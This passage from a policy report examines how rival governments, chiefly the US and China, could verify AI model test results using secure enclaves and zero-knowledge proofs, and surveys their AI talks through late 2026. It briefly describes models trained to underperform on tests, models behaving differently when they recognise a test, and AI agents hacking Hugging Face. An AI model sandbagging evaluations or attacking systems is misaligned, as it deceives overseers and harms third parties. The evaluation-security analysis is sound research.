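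The published accounts don't give the cost of either pilot. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing a 2023 figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Developing the software has cost much more. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10.9 million for this work. NIST, an American government agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets.

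Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured costs on a cheaper kind of enclave that had no graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs large models. Running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. At those prices, the American cyber test of o1, at its upper limit of 40 million tokens, would cost $2,320 instead of $48. It would take one enclave about eight months, compared with a little over two days on the graphics processor. The enclave itself only doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounts for most of the remaining increase.

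Leading models need many chips working together, so the links between chips need protection too. The H100 chip used in both pilots was the first graphics processor with an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the traffic between them. Encryption doesn't hide when the chips communicate, though, and the team behind the 2024 pilot warned that this timing might reveal something about a model's design. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is large clusters of enclaves.

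### How can mathematics prove a score?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short number that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the test and issues a proof that the committed weights produced the stated score. Anyone can check the proof on their own computer without seeing the weights.

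To make such a proof, the developer breaks the model's calculation into many small steps and rewrites each as an expression that equals zero if the step is correct. After the developer has committed to all the results, the tester chooses a random multiplier for each one. The multiplied results should add up to zero. Errors of 5 in one step and −5 in another would cancel out without multipliers, but multipliers of 2 and 9 would make the total 10 − 45, or −35, which exposes the error. Real systems choose from so many multipliers that a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. With further mathematics, the tester can check the total without adding up every step, and the developer can use random masks to hide the weights.

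The developer has to run the model itself, so it sees the test questions. South and colleagues describe a setup in which the weights are private but the inputs are public. A government could use such a proof with a published benchmark, or with questions it is willing to use only once, but not with a classified test.

Proofs have become much faster. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a system that can prove 4,096 tokens from a model more than twice that size in 92.5 seconds. He also describes FlashProve, a new system from Anthropic that works on a much larger model. It processes about 111 tokens a second, but by default each proof checks only one new token at the end of a passage of 1,024 tokens.

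| System | Model | Measured speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems need about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving time per token. Where a comparison was reported, proving was 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model. Another approach saves time by proving only a sample of the model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports using this approach only once on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

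At Sable's speed, one graphics processor could prove all 40 million tokens of the o1 cyber test in about ten days for roughly $625, so time and money are no longer the main obstacles for a model the size of Sable's. But Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond a trillion weights, which is about 30 times the size of Sable's model. The tests are also too long. An attempt with 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each would produce a transcript of 100,000 tokens, and the longest transcript Sable has proved is 16,384 tokens.

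Sable also lacks the step that hides the weights, so it is meant for open-weight models. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and the cyber test would need almost half that many. FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't check the random choices a model makes between likely tokens, and a developer could cut a reply short without failing the check. Solberg built a competing system, but he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and with hiding the weights.

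The proof applies to a slightly altered version of the model. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ from one computer to another. A proof needs every step to be exact, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. That is close enough for most purposes, but a developer could reasonably object if a model crossed an agreed danger threshold by a single point.

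### Would rivals trust the chips?

An enclave protects secrets only if attackers can't forge its attestation report, and researchers forged such reports in both 2025 and 2026. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption on these servers always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text. They couldn't read the text, but they could recognise repeats, which they used to work out the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. They could then sign a false report for any program. They also passed off a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, which let them run AI programs without any protection.

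The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such an attack. Intel has indicated that it can't fix current chips with a software update. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October, weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, on servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protection, because the attacker has to open the server. In ordinary use, the cloud company guards the building and has little reason to steal its customers' data. But in a test between rivals, one of them may own the building. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular chips in places known to be secure. For a joint test, that could mean a room that neither side can enter alone, with seals on the servers like those on the recording cabins at nuclear tests.

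Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors using software alone, so guarding the room wouldn't have stopped the attack. Someone in control of the host computer could load old, faulty firmware (the chip's built-in software), steal the secret, and then forge reports that the firmware was up to date. The attack works on the first generation of AMD processors with this type of enclave, and Shen and Qin don't claim that it works on later ones. Shen and Qin, who are based at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university, reported the flaws to AMD before publishing them, but an intelligence agency that found a similar flaw might keep it secret and use it.

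A government must also trust the company that made the chip. Both OpenMined pilots and the test by Schnabl and colleagues used hardware from American companies. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave fails if the manufacturer and the cloud provider conspire against the user, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys that certify its chips. They are somewhat reassured that the chip's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so nobody can alter it for just one victim. But a dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real enclave. Beijing would have to consider whether Washington could order an American company to do that, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

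The two sides face different risks. If an American developer's model ran on American chips, its weights would be fairly safe, but the Chinese tester would risk having its questions leaked and receiving a false score. Running the test separately on chips from both countries would help guard against a false score, because each government could rely on the report it trusted. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, since breaking a single enclave is enough to leak the weights and the questions. A zero-knowledge proof would protect the score without any trusted chip, but the tester would have to reveal its questions.

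Bucknall and colleagues also warn that designing new hardware for such checks together could require each side to reveal how its own chips work. They note that some proposals avoid this with a device that doesn't depend on the design of the AI chip it monitors.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

A secure test is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes a signed record of the result, with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the grading code. The developer then serves its customers from another enclave, which runs a model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the record. Each customer can also get a signed statement that a particular answer came from the tested model.

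This requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves. Even a minor update to the model would change the fingerprint and require a new test. The same weights can also behave very differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards, so the record would need to cover those too.

Commitments offer a lighter check. The testers could use the product from ordinary accounts and ask the developer to prove that a few randomly chosen answers came from the committed weights. The developer wouldn't know in advance which answers would be checked, so using a different model would risk detection.

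Neither method can show that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. They would suit an agreement about chatbots sold to the public, but not a ban on models used only inside the laboratory. They also can't detect whether a developer has trained a model to do badly on tests. An enclave would run such a model correctly and certify the misleading score.

### What do testers lose when only a score comes out?

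The American and British testers could correct for o1's trouble with its tools because they saw it happen. If they had received only a score, they might have concluded that the model was weak. Red teaming would suffer even more, because an attacker studies each answer before deciding what to try next. In an enclave, the developer would also have to approve every new piece of code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting testers practise on a mock model, which would help them find faults in their own software but wouldn't show how the real model behaves.

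The enclave could release a few more totals without releasing any answers, such as how many attempts ended in a refusal, how many in a tool error and how many because the model ran out of turns. If half the attempts ended in tool errors, the testers would know not to trust the score.

The enclave could also release the model's answers, as it did in Google's pilot, where AVERI's staff read and graded them. That made sense for a model already on public sale, but the answers of an unreleased model without safeguards could be what the developer most wants to protect. The two sides could instead explore freely on a released model and use the enclave only for a final test of the unreleased one.

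### How much can yes-or-no answers give away?

Repeated yes-or-no answers could reveal a test score, just as they could reveal the amount of plutonium in a warhead. Suppose a model has solved 73 of 100 tasks, and the developer agrees to reveal only whether the score reaches a number the tester chooses. The tester can halve the remaining range each time:

| Question | Answer | Scores still possible |
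|---|---|---|
| At least 51? | Yes | 51 to 100 |
| At least 76? | No | 51 to 75 |
| At least 63? | Yes | 63 to 75 |
| At least 69? | Yes | 69 to 75 |
| At least 72? | Yes | 72 to 75 |
| At least 74? | No | 72 or 73 |
| At least 73? | Yes | 73 |

Seven answers reveal the exact score. A cap of two answers would have left 25 possible scores, and a single question fixed in advance, such as whether the score reaches 60, would have left 41. Whatever questions the tester chooses, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, so two answers can distinguish at most four.

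The cap has to cover every test of the same model, or the tester could continue the search in the next session. It should also cover close variants, because an update released a month later will probably have a similar score, and a rival that got two new questions for each update could soon narrow the range again.

The same limit applies to secrets other than the score. A dishonest tester could write grading code that reports on the model's design instead of its performance. Sixteen answers would reveal the model's width if it was less than 65,536. The weights themselves are much safer, since each answer can carry only one of the file's trillions of binary digits. The developer's main protection is to read the grading code before approving it, and the cap limits the damage if the developer misses something.

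A very low cap also makes the result less reliable. A model that solves 60% of such tasks on average will score between 55 and 65 on a set of 100 about two-thirds of the time. If the agreed threshold is 60, the yes-or-no result will depend largely on luck, and the tester won't know how close the score was. The two sides could allow one repeat with new questions, which would reveal one more yes-or-no answer about the developer's model.

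## What joint work have experts and governments proposed for the United States and China?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the American government expects the two to compare how they test models. Neither is known to have proposed a joint test. Experts disagree about how far the two countries should go, but most of those who favour talks would start with information that is not very sensitive and leave out closed models.

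### What have the governments done since 2024?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's North America department rather than its arms control department. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because the two governments had negotiated only when and how to announce it. The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office.

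MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find unknown software flaws. The next month, Trump visited Beijing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. That summer, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

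China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", but Asia Society found that Washington had not issued a matching statement by July. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

In early September, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported an American idea for laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026) reported that Bessent, who was to lead the American side, was also warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security.

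A few days later in Washington, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up the channel. Neither quoted passage mentions testing or access to models.

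Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This appears to be the closest either government has come to publicly discussing joint testing. But two governments can compare methods without sharing a model or running a test together, and this was an American official's account of what both sides expected.

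The leaders met again in Shenzhen the following week. Trump spoke against global AI rules there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November, but searches in early December found no report that it had taken place.

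### From incident warnings to closed models

The table lists the main options in order of the access they require.

| Option | What a rival could still learn | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | What a model did, and which defences failed | Agreed in September |
| Shared definitions | Which abilities a government fears most | None announced |
| Exchange of testing methods | Elicitation techniques, gaps in the testers' knowledge | Expected, according to Bessent |
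| Parallel tests of each side's own models | Roughly how far ahead or behind the other side is | None announced |
| Joint tests of open-weight models | The testers' questions and skill | None announced |
| Access to closed models | Abilities and weaknesses that outsiders can't measure | None announced |

One government can warn another about an AI attack without giving it access to the model. In July 2026, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. If similar agents attacked a Chinese company, Washington could tell Beijing which internet addresses to block without describing the model behind the attack. Beijing would still learn that an American model could carry out the attack, and might reveal which of its defences had failed if it asked for help.

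Chinese scholars support the incident channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to recognise their shared vulnerabilities. He wants named contacts and agreed categories of incident. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when to make contact, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing", which could include incidents that are already public, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

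The main doubt about the channel is whether anyone would answer. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok also note that the plan leaves out private companies, although a developer will often be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

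In January 2025, RAND proposed that the United States and China work on non-technical subjects such as shared definitions. It suggested comparing the two countries' guides to managing AI risk, defining "red lines" (abilities or behaviour that should cause alarm), and discussing how to run a safety institute. It reasoned that these talks would generally avoid the most sensitive technical details, and that experts who already knew each other would find it easier to cooperate later. Bucknall and colleagues likewise rated written protocols as the safest area for joint work.

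Asia Society considers the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework a natural starting point for a technical agenda between the United States and China. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and it grades risks by severity.

Red lines are more contentious. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could set them for dangers such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity threats and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious until the two sides trust each other more. A red line precise enough to test might also expose a government's weaknesses, just as publishing a threshold for the classified American benchmark could. A vaguer red line would be safer to publish, but each side could interpret it differently.

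### Should they exchange testing methods?

MacCarthy and Schonander would go further than RAND. They propose regular meetings at which technical experts from both governments explain how they test models before release and what they do about the dangers they find. The first subjects would be cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt safety measures because it found them useful, without requiring anything from the other in return. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

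MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal avoids the problem of detecting cheating, since neither country would have promised anything. It also keeps export controls on chips out of the talks. But they say little about what the methods might reveal. RAND had warned that a test of whether a model can help with hacking could also help someone train that ability into a model. It also noted that research into models' inner workings, done mainly for safety, had in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

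The two positions are easier to reconcile on the topics Sheehan suggested discussing at a Brookings event in October. These were how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build secure test environments. A Chinese expert could learn to spot a model that was hiding its abilities without learning how to make it better at hacking. These topics resemble the "evasive" abilities that Guest and Williams consider safer to discuss with a rival. They would be a better place to start than cyberattacks, which are at the top of MacCarthy and Schonander's list.

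China might restrict the exchange too. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. The ministries said they wanted to prevent AI technology from escaping control or spreading improperly while allowing normal international exchanges. Depending on the final rules, Chinese experts might need permission to explain some of their methods.

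### How far could they go towards joint tests?

In parallel tests, each government would run an agreed test on its own country's models and tell the other the results. Neither side's testers would have access to the other's models, but a full set of scores would still show how advanced those models were. Reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold would reveal less. The greater difficulty is that a government with an unusually dangerous model would have a reason to understate the model's abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two sides share evaluations of particular risks, but not that either side check the other's results.

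Those who want binding limits would need such checks. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants safety agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He wants the United States to keep competing alongside these agreements, with tighter export controls to keep its lead as large as possible. The draft treaty on superintelligence, which takes the atomic agency's confidentiality rules as a precedent, would involve much deeper inspection than anything the two governments have discussed.

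Asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no." He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require, and that for now they should discuss standards and principles instead. He objects to a binding deal, which doesn't rule out a test meant only to improve testing.

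Open-weight models would be the easiest to test together because neither side would have to hand over anything secret. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover the security of these models, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards last once the weights are public. They don't specifically propose joint tests, but experts from both countries could study this problem by fine-tuning the same published model and seeing which safeguards survive. The experts would have to choose harmless examples, or each side would learn how to remove the other's protections.

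Chinese scholars might welcome such work. Zhou praised China's emphasis on open-source technology and said its cooperation on AI was open to developed countries. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would object if Washington used the talks to press Chinese companies to stop publishing their models. Chinese officials might also remember that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's results on DeepSeek to advertise American dominance. The two sides could agree beforehand on how to publish the findings, and perhaps start with an American open-weight model.

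The two countries disagree most about access to closed models. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access to a system necessary for assessing its safety properly. They are right on the technical point, but officials in Washington can easily take the argument as a demand for sensitive technology, especially after Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such access off the agenda. Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, which makes an American offer of access unlikely.

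In September, Xi urged the United States and China to "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China considers Washington's "zero sum" thinking the main problem. Xi did not ask for access to American models in his reported remarks, nor did China in the announcement quoted by ChinaTechNews. Beijing's proposed export controls suggest that it intends to keep guarding its own technology.

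### Who would sit on each side?

Asia Society argues that even willing leaders would struggle to put an agreement into practice. A government needs people who can test models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get decisions from top leaders. In both countries, these people work in different organisations.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
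| Leading the talks | Treasury, under Bessent | He Lifeng in September; possibly Cai Qi later |
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Regulating AI at home | No agency that licenses models | Cyberspace Administration of China, among others |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
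| Cyber security and intelligence | NSA, CISA, Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security |

Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, and Asia Society thinks serious talks must include it. But it is politically weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. CAISI's presence in Beijing would also be awkward because its job includes publishing unflattering assessments of Chinese models.

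China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the ministries that manage AI. Cai Qi, one of China's seven most senior leaders and effectively Xi's chief of staff, would have that authority. MacCarthy and Schonander mention rumours that he might lead the Chinese side, and they worry that the meeting would become political. They advise Washington to send officials of suitable rank and people who understand the technology.

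The Chinese testers present other difficulties. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network, so Beijing would have to decide which members could speak for the country. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. Asia Society will be watching for Zeng Yi, the respected researcher who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side. According to Asia Society, American officials haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

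Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years. The process might then produce a channel between testing bodies, political oversight of that channel, and a few narrow agreements on risks that both sides already recognise. The missing institutions are a good explanation for slow progress on exchanging methods, but a much weaker one for the lack of access to closed models. American officials and experts object to the access itself, so they would refuse even a better-organised Chinese tester.

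### Why are intelligence agencies awkward partners?

Judging whether an AI-written attack would work against a real power company takes the kind of expertise that NSA staff brought to the American test of o1. But the NSA is also a spy agency, and its director commands the military's cyber operations. China's Ministry of State Security also combines cyber expertise with intelligence work.

Triolo argues that political authority will help only if the delegations also include people with expertise in AI, cyber operations and intelligence. Asia Society agrees that the NSA has valuable expertise and that the agency will insist on a major role in assessing models at home, but doubts that it belongs in the first stages of the talks. Chinese delegates would reasonably assume that NSA officers had come to collect information, and would say less. The NSA would also worry that its officers' questions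 might reveal what it didn't know.

The agencies could instead stay out of the meetings, advising civilian delegates beforehand on what to withhold and helping them interpret the answers afterwards. That would make the meetings less tense, but both sides would know that the agencies were still getting the information. The civilians might also have to delay answering the hardest technical questions until someone at home had cleared a reply.

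Some subjects depend less on the NSA than others. Asia Society suggests that a technical exchange may be easiest to begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to get such weapons. It considers cyberattacks more sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation. Yet the proposal that Reuters reported in September concerned cyberattacks, which the best-informed officials are least able to discuss.

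Weapons tests contain secrets too, so this would work only if the delegates discussed safeguards rather than test questions. They could compare lists of warning signs like the one the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier. Neither side would have to see the other's models, but each government would first need to check that its list wouldn't help someone build a weapon.
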